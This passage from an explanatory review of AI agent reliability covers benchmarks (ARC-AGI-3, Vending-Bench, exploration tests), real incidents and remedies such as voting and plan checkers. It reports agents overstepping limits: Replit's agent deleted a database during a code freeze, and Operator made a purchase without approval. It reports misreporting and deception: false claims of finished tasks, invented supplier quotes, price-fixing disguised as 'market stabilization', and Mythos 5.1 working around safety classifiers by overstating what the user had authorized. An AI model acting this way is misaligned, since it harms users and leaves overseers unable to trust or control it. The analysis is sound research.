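| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 26% | −0.23 |

All four models named most of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them still did worse on average than a program that ignored the warning signs. The models sometimes did too little in response to a problem and sometimes too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed congestion at the port but counted 104 units stuck behind it as available supply, and ordered nothing while it was out of stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units. It already had 117 units in transit and sold about 20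 a week.

By itself, the table's third column is a poor measure of the gap. An order placed weeks earlier can cause a shortage, and models were more likely to notice a problem in weeks when it was severe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had fewer shortages than Claude Sonnet 5 despite much worse skill, probably because it overspent on protection.

In the bandit game, Gemma 2 had calculated which button to press, but a model in STOCKTAKE that writes "the port is congested" may have no idea how many units to order. Some of the lost skill could come from not knowing the right response. The reference program also has an advantage, since it is given the exact probabilities behind the simulation and the agents get only a description in words. Still, STOCKTAKE shows that recognizing problems was not these models' main weakness.

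### Exploration with noisy measurements

Newer models also still struggle to divide their effort between new and familiar options. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidates, most of them useless, and a limit of 60 measurements. Every reading contains some error, so a high one may be luck. The agent can use each measurement to test a new candidate or recheck an old one, and at the end it nominates the candidate it thinks is best.

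On the main version of the test, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for re-tests. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It used only 14% and often nominated a candidate it had measured once. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five, used 44%.

Every model nominated a worse candidate than the simpler of these scripts. The margins were small. The models' candidates had average true values of 7.62 to 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the script's, and the best possible value was 8.76. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the same script, though that lead could be due to chance. The models ran with little or no reasoning and no tools, so the results may understate what they could do in ordinary use. The study measured how well the models explored, but did not check whether they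 had first worked out a better plan.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests exploration and action together, in games that come with no instructions. The agent sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and how to win, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are hidden, including 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

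The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent finishes in a, the level's score is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first.

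The foundation's claim that people can solve all of the games means that some people can, not that the typical player can. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

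Leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By November, according to ARC Prize, three companies had models above 97%.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% |
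| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

Part of this rise came from a change of scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which kept only the notes the model wrote. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Even the lower score is far above any model's score in the spring. In one set of runs with the second scaffold, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

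An agent with a large knowing-doing gap could not play well, because it would learn a game's rules and then waste actions by ignoring them, as earlier models did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. In another game, GPT-5.5 recognized that two objects mirrored each other, but it kept switching to other theories and didn't build a plan on the right one.

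However, ARC-AGI-3 leaves out the main difficulty of a bandit problem, which is judging whether a good result was luck. Its games are deterministic, so pressing a key once shows what it does in that situation. Developers may also have trained models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and made the hidden games different from the public ones to reduce the advantage from such training.

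In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complicated card game up to 30 times without noticeably improving. They had the rulebook at hand and were encouraged to take notes, but all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. The newer models that now do well on ARC-AGI-3 may learn the card game faster.

### Habits from training data

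Schmied and colleagues suggest that the frequency bias comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue existing text. Reinforcement learning reduced the bias, but it remained high in histories with many repetitions.

A model's prior associations with words can also affect its choices. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested this by giving the arms names that pointed towards the best choice or away from it. In one three-arm version set in a clothing business, OLMo-3.1-32B tried just one arm on average with either kind of name. Its regret, scaled to be comparable across games, was 0.00 with helpful names and 1.00 with misleading ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all three arms, and its regret rose only from 0.15 to 0.22.

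Labels also affected exploration in Schmied's tests. When the ten buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the share that the largest Gemma model tried rose from 65% to almost 90%. A model with a strong expectation about the answer explores less. This saves time when the expectation is right, but on ARC-AGI-3 a wrong one led GPT-5.5 to treat a key-matching game as the arcade game Breakout and waste actions.

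Training seems able to correct these habits in language models. When Schmied's team trained the smallest Gemma model on 32,000 games played by UCB, the model's regret fell to about UCB's level. Its original training data probably contained too few such examples.

### Too little exploration

Much of what Schmied and colleagues measured as a knowing-doing gap was a reluctance to try new buttons, and forcing the models to try them all removed most of the loss. Karim and Keon found something similar in their laboratory with the three models that re-tested candidates too often. Giving these models a running summary of their readings, or an explanation of where good candidates tend to lie, changed the share of re-tests by no more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced the share of re-tests in all three models, and two of them then chose much better candidates on real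 protein data.

These models had trouble thinking of new candidates worth trying, since the laboratory rejected most of their proposals. On one protein dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per run of 60 measurements. An agent playing a bandit game can't have this problem, because the prompt lists every button. Apparently greedy behavior can therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

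A lack of exploration explains little of the STOCKTAKE results, because the agents placed bad orders even though they already had the rules, the prices and mostly correct diagnoses.

### Reasoning that does not settle the action

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' actions follow their beliefs in simple grid worlds. They estimated those beliefs from both the models' reports and their internal activity. Information about the situation and the value of different actions was often more reliable in the models' internal activity than in their behaviour. Models tended to settle on an action at a recognizable point in their reasoning, but changes in their beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred action.

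Deb and Krishnan cite a related study of tool use in which researchers could read from a model's internal activity both whether it judged a tool necessary and whether it was going to call one. The two signals diverged in the model's later layers, so a correct judgment could have little effect on the model's output.

Written reasoning still influences actions. The Gemma models tried far more buttons when they reasoned first. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the smallest model barely matched the level it had reached with reasoning and no training. When the smallest model had twice as much space for reasoning during training, it matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model. The tool-use results for Qwen3-235B also suggest that reasoning influences actions.

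A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), instead argues that models act wrongly because they are bad at tracking changing values through a procedure. It recommends having the model write a program and then running the program. This explanation fits failures to carry out a supplied plan, such as the Tower of Hanoi errors, but it fits the bandit result less well, because Gemma 2 usually calculated correctly and went wrong at the last and easiest step.

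### Perception, memory and the scaffold

Some agents appear not to act on what they have worked out because they no longer have it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI pointed out that the official scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair. It later began publishing results from both kinds of scaffold.

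GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning per move. In the standard scaffold, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with reasoning turned off.

Others attribute the failure to perception. A text-based agent receives an ARC-AGI-3 screen as thousands of numbers and has to reconstruct the walls, objects and paths from them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game, presented in several forms. The model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when given raw numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. People need about 10. This was a single trial of one level.

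In a second test, the model failed a harder level from pictures alone but solved it in six actions after reading a briefing. The briefing explained what each object did and how the game worked, which a player is supposed to discover. The test therefore shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but provides little evidence about whether it could see the screen properly. Across the public games, Banwait's agent scored 59.4% without automatically generated descriptions of the screen and 63.5% with them, a difference too small for perception to be the main obstacle.

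The ARC Prize Foundation rejects the perception explanation, citing a game in which Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a specially designed scaffold. This argument is also weak, because such a scaffold can handle some of the perception for the model. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero both with and without the scaffold.

Gemma 2 had just written out the correct scores, and they were still in its context when it pressed a different button from the one they favored. Neither perception nor lost memory can therefore explain the original gap.

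## What goes wrong in long runs and in real use?

A bandit game repeats one kind of choice for a few dozen pulls, whereas running even a tiny business takes many kinds of decisions over months. Each decision may be easy, but the agent has to keep track of what it has ordered, sold and promised. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated business to see how long models could keep doing this, and later gave agents real shops to run.

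### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had nine models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and checks its storage and bank balance. It instructs a second agent to do the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine, collecting the cash and setting prices. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also wait for the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and a notice of any new email. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the date.

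A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. It typically uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which is its cash plus unsold stock at cost price.

The researchers ran each model five times. One person also did the job for five hours, with the same tools and no preparation. The table shows some of the results.

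| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Lowest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the person. In its best run, it tracked how fast each product sold and found that sales rose at weekends, which the person didn't notice. But it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. Its worst run still ended with a net worth of $476, but only because an idle business loses just $2 a day.

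A single human run can't show how much people's results vary. The person who did it thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they repeated the job, which is plausible but untested.

### How a late delivery ended a business

Most of the collapses began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent usually treated the error as a sign of something much worse.

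In its shortest run, which lost $24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misstated a rule, writing that the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then emailed a notice that it was closing the business. The $2 fee continued, so it wrote to the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". From then on, whenever the scaffold automatically reminded it to continue, it replied that the business no longer existed.

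Other models reacted differently to the same kind of mistake. One of them, o3-mini, began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and went about 1,300 messages without a valid call. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action and shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

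Recovery was rare but possible. Early in one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it found that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

The scaffold made these situations harder to escape because it repeated the same reminder each time, which gave the agent no new information. A message that the goods were still on their way might have prevented many of the collapses. But real businesses also receive vague emails and error messages, and the models here were poor at checking simple explanations before acting on dramatic ones.

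### Was a full context window to blame?

Running out of space in the *context window*, the amount of text a model can read at once, does not seem to explain the agents' failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across the nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

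This correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. That figure doesn't prove the opposite either, since a model that uses few messages per day will tend to stop selling later and fill its memory later.

Two other findings matter more, and they indicate that too little memory was probably not the main cause. The models could all accept at least 100,000 tokens, so 30,000 was well within their limits. GPT-4o mini, tested with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, also did worse with the larger ones. Forgetting could still have made recovery harder. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point.

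### Vending-Bench 2 and the scores of 2026

The second version of Andon Labs' benchmark simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final money balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports averages of just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182 in July 2026.

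According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The record is about 18% of that. The true gap could be smaller because the estimate is a calculation rather than a result a person achieved. An average of five runs doesn't show whether one of them collapsed.

Newer models have not always done better. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists failures more typical of far weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes.

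Andon Labs suspects that memory problems explain why Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in this case. When a long history reaches the context limit, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, which is called *compaction*. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which led to more than twice as many compactions. It did much better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. The reasoning setting affects more than the number of compactions, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't seem to apply to Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), that model scored below Opus 4.7 at every setting and showed no similar improvement when it reasoned less.

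In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete. The strongest models rarely lose track of the task, but they break rules that a real shop would have to keep. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so an agent could score well without cheating customers.

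In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and described how the agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

In these runs, only money counted and complaints had no effect, and the models often wrote that they knew they were in a simulation, so they may behave better in a real shop. It is also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well or badly. For this reason *AutoVend* (2026), one of several newer business simulations, also measures how well the agent runs each of its sites.

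### The same job with real customers

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

Most of the losses came from how Claudius set prices. It quoted prices without checking what the goods cost, and sold tungsten cubes, which staff had begun requesting for fun, at a substantial loss. It gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away for free. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

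Some of its other mistakes resemble the collapses in the simulation. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. But it also had to deal with customers who could argue, joke and plead. Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula that responded to prices, so a model could do well there without ever having to refuse a discount.

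In the second phase, described in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the companies switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including access to customer records and each item's purchase cost. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent as its chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable. Because the models and tools changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

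Customers could still talk the agent, Claudius, into bad decisions, and it still made legal mistakes. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for a later delivery of onions until a staff member pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. It also offered someone a job as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic distinguishes between a "capable" agent and a "completely robust" one, and doesn't consider Claudius completely robust. A similar shop in a newspaper's office lost money, according to Futurism.

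Many of Anthropic's staff enjoy finding a model's weak points, so as customers they probably manipulated the agent more than ordinary shoppers would. They were also more forgiving than ordinary shoppers would have been when the agent made up a bank account.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes (a "code freeze"), but it deleted the app's live database and then told him it could not restore the data. Lemkin soon corrected this in a post that LatestLY reproduces: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

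The model broke an explicit instruction and also gave false information about the damage. The false information could have done more harm than the broken instruction if Lemkin had believed it and started over from scratch.

The agent was able to delete the database because it had permission to change the production copy, which customers use. Software teams normally keep a separate development copy, where mistakes are harmless. The code freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating the two databases automatically and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The backups did exist, and they limited the harm.

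Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an earlier action without any record of what produced it.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. OpenAI said in its announcement that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address and logins for grocery delivery services. Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking him. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

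The model treated a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, and then skipped the approval step. The wording was slightly ambiguous, since someone who asks for eggs "I can have delivered" might want them delivered. But the approval step exists for such cases, and the model could have resolved the ambiguity by asking.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests that the mistake had happened more than once, and that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model to request confirmation. Fowler's account was logged in and able to pay, and evidently no other safeguard could stop the order. If the software had blocked every purchase until he pressed a button, he could have corrected the same misunderstanding in a few seconds. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements. Its *Operator System Card*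 (2025) had already listed "model mistakes" as one of three specific areas of risk.

### Six kinds of failure

These cases and the studies of failed trajectories suggest a short classification.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of state | The agent acts on a view of the situation that doesn't match the records | Gemini 1.5 Pro cut back because it was "out of money" with about $250 left |
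| Misreading feedback | The agent draws the wrong conclusion from a result or message | Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a restocking error for a system failure |
| Repeating a failed action | The agent does the same thing again although nothing has changed | o3-mini described tool calls in words for about 1,300 messages |
| Breaking a rule | The agent does something forbidden or skips a required step | Operator bought the eggs without approval |
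| Stopping early | The agent gives up, or finishes, while it could still complete the task | Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed |
| Reporting success falsely | The agent claims to have done something that it hasn't | Earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds in Vending-Bench |

A single run can contain several of these failures. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread an error, lost track of whether its business existed, and stopped. Researchers who classify runs by their first error would count this as misreading feedback, while those who go by how the run ended would count it as stopping early. The published frequency of each failure therefore depends on how runs are classified as well as on the models.

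In the first Vending-Bench, every model stopped selling before the end of its runs, on average. The average stopping point ranged from 13% of the way through for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stopping early was a smaller problem in τ-bench's short shop conversations, where GPT-4o failed more often through wrong tool calls or wrong information than through unfinished work.

Agents still often break rules in recent tests that check for this, such as ShellBench, where about one run in six failed a safety criterion. Fewer studies count how often agents lose track of state or repeat actions, perhaps because a reviewer has to read a long stretch of a trajectory to recognize either problem.

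False reports of success matter more than their number suggests, because they remove the user's reason to check the work. About one in seven of the AgentSWE builders' final reports contained one. Newer models seem to make them less often. Digital Applied (2026), citing one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that in one test Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 65.2% of cases, and Claude Fable 5 in 4.6%. The test compares models under the same conditions, so neither figure is a rate for everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the newest of these models is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

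An agent can also leave a false impression without lying, as in the many failed Thinkingbox runs that ended normally. Overconfidence can likewise leave the user with a wrong report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### What incidents can't show

The Replit and Operator cases prove that these failures can happen and show which safeguards were missing, but they don't show how often the failures happen. Estimating that would require knowing how many times a Replit agent worked through a code freeze without touching the database, or how many times Operator asked for approval as it should. One deletion in a thousand such runs would make the agent unusable for most businesses, while one in ten million might be a better record than that of human programmers.

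Publicly reported incidents also overrepresent dramatic failures and leave out most of the less noticeable ones. Lemkin and Fowler both had large audiences and striking stories to tell. When an agent enters a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the press doesn't report it, and the user may never notice.

Incident records can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which contains text generated by AI, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. A count of such records by severity would treat this incident as far more serious than it was.

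Companies that run agents can better measure how often failures happen, because they know how many runs there were. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales by that month, so it could compare its failures with a known amount of business. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models. It found cases in which Mythos 5.1, while trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored *completions* (single outputs of the model).

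Even at that rate, such behaviour could affect a larger share of long runs. If a run takes 100 completions, a rate just under 0.01% per completion would allow it in almost one run in 100. The true share could be much lower, since the figure is an upper limit and several cases may belong to the same run. It could also be higher, because monitoring may miss some cases.

A record with no failures at all also needs a known number of runs. If an agent fails with probability r on each run, independently, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

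r ≈ 3 / n

so after n runs without a failure, the true rate is probably below 3/n. A hundred good runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. An airline that wanted to show that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 would need about 30,000 conversations in a row without one, and somebody would have to check them all.

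## What makes agents more reliable, and by how much?

If an airline's agent fails too often, the airline can run the agent several times and compare the answers, check each action before it takes effect, train the agent to behave more consistently, or limit the damage a mistake can do. None of these remedies requires waiting for a better model, but each depends on conditions that only some tasks meet.

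### Voting among several attempts

Suppose an agent answers 90% of questions correctly, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If it makes three attempts and a program takes the majority answer, that answer is right when all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If an agent's errors are random, taking the majority answer from three attempts would raise its success rate from 90% to 97.2%. But if it always gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of the questions, voting leaves the rate at 90%. If half of its errors repeat in this way and the rest are random, voting raises the rate to about 94%.

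In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) measured how much voting helps real agents. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search and open documents from a small set. Each question required facts from more than one document.

| Model | One run (%) | Majority of three (%) | Accuracy when all three agree (%) | Questions on which all three agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
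| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting raised GPT-5's score of 79.6% by half a point, but would have raised it to about 89% if errors had been independent. Even with ten votes, the largest gain was 4.4 points, for Llama, and Gemini did slightly worse than with one.

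Mehta's explanation is that a wrong early search sends the rest of a run in the wrong direction. This explains why one run fails, but several runs fail together only if they also make the same mistake. The data fit this for two of the models, Claude and GPT-5, whose runs had diverged by the second step on only 4–6% of questions.

Disagreement between runs was more useful as a signal to ask a person for help. If GPT-5 answered only when three runs agreed, the figures in the table imply that it would hand over 45% of the questions, including about two-thirds of those it would get wrong. Much of that help would be unnecessary, since a single run would have answered about 69% of the handed-over questions correctly. About 7% of all questions would still get a wrong answer that nobody reviewed. For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement between runs was almost useless as a sign that an answer was correct.

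Agreement also had better discrimination than the agents' stated confidence. In the three models Mehta compared, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing.

Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers that the grader consistently marked wrong were correct but written differently than expected, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

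Repeating these runs was harmless because the agents only read documents. An agent that cancels bookings would have to vote on each proposed action before carrying it out.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, where the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. With voting, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, made every move correctly.

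The scaffold sent a separate request for every move. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold kept collecting replies until one answer had three more votes than any other.

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. The chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

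P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At a per-step accuracy of p = 0.999, roughly the model's accuracy here, the model would almost certainly make an error in a million steps without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A weaker model with p = 0.99 would need a lead of four to reach 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

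The formula assumes independent errors. To make errors more independent, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as shorter ones. Such replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

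Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model didn't have to invent one. A short description of the disks is enough to determine the next move. Each step is easy enough that the model gives the right answer far more often than any wrong one. Each step also has only one right answer, so a program can count votes by matching identical replies. No disk moves until the vote is over. The researchers also knew the correct moves, so they could test the model on a sample of steps beforehand.

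An airline conversation has few of these features. The agent can word a good reply in many ways, only the customer knows some of the relevant facts, and nobody can list the steps in advance. Voting could still help with parts of the job, such as choosing which fare rule applies. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems people or models can split into steps this small.

### Splitting a task and shortening its history

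When Pushkin and Abbé applied step-by-step voting to Checkers Jumping, it failed because o4-mini kept making the same wrong move on a few hard steps. Their remedy, LEAD, has the model look ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and the scaffold takes a vote among the moves these continuations give for the current step. A bad move may cause a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

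With 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with ordinary voting to 56% with LEAD. With 13 pieces, it rose from 0% to 76%. LEAD can't help when all the first votes agree on a wrong move, because it looks ahead only after a disagreement.

The same experiments included a controlled comparison of two ways to manage a model's context. In one, the model made as many moves as it chose in each reply, then continued from the position it had reached with a fresh context. In the other, it made one move per request. Both methods discard old history, but only the second does so after every move.

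Models generally did better when asked for one move at a time rather than several, so the benefit did not come only from a shorter history. The exception was GPT-5.2, which benefits from its own earlier correct moves and did better on larger puzzles with several moves per reply. The best amount of history to keep therefore depends on the model, and a scaffold can worsen some models' results even if it helps others.

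### Checking plans with a program

A program can check a model's answer against the rules of the task, rather than against the model's other answers as voting does. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes building planning systems around such checkers.

In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model proposes a complete plan, and one or more checkers examine it. If a checker finds a fault, the system sends the model a description of the fault and asks for another plan. The loop ends when every checker of hard constraints, such as a budget or a timetable, accepts the plan. People help write the rules and clarify the request, but they don't take part in each round.

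The guarantee depends on the checker being *sound*, meaning it never accepts a plan that breaks its rules. In Blocks World, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, a program called VAL can check every action against formal rules. GPT-4 solved about 34% of these problems in one attempt. With feedback from VAL, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% on a delivery problem called Logistics.

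If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved 99.8% of the Blocks World problems. The lower result suggests that the model kept failing on particular problems even with feedback from VAL about its errors. A sound checker can reject every bad plan, but a problem is solved only if the model generates a correct one. In a version of Blocks World with the same rules but disguised names, performance reached only about 10%.

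Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that models can't reliably check their own plans. They cited an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 did worse when it criticized and revised its answers than when it answered once, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and finished with a wrong one. These results come from models of 2024 and earlier. The paper's claim that language models can't plan by themselves is hard to maintain now that agents finish software tasks lasting a day or more. The case for a checker doesn't depend on that claim, since even a good planner makes mistakes.

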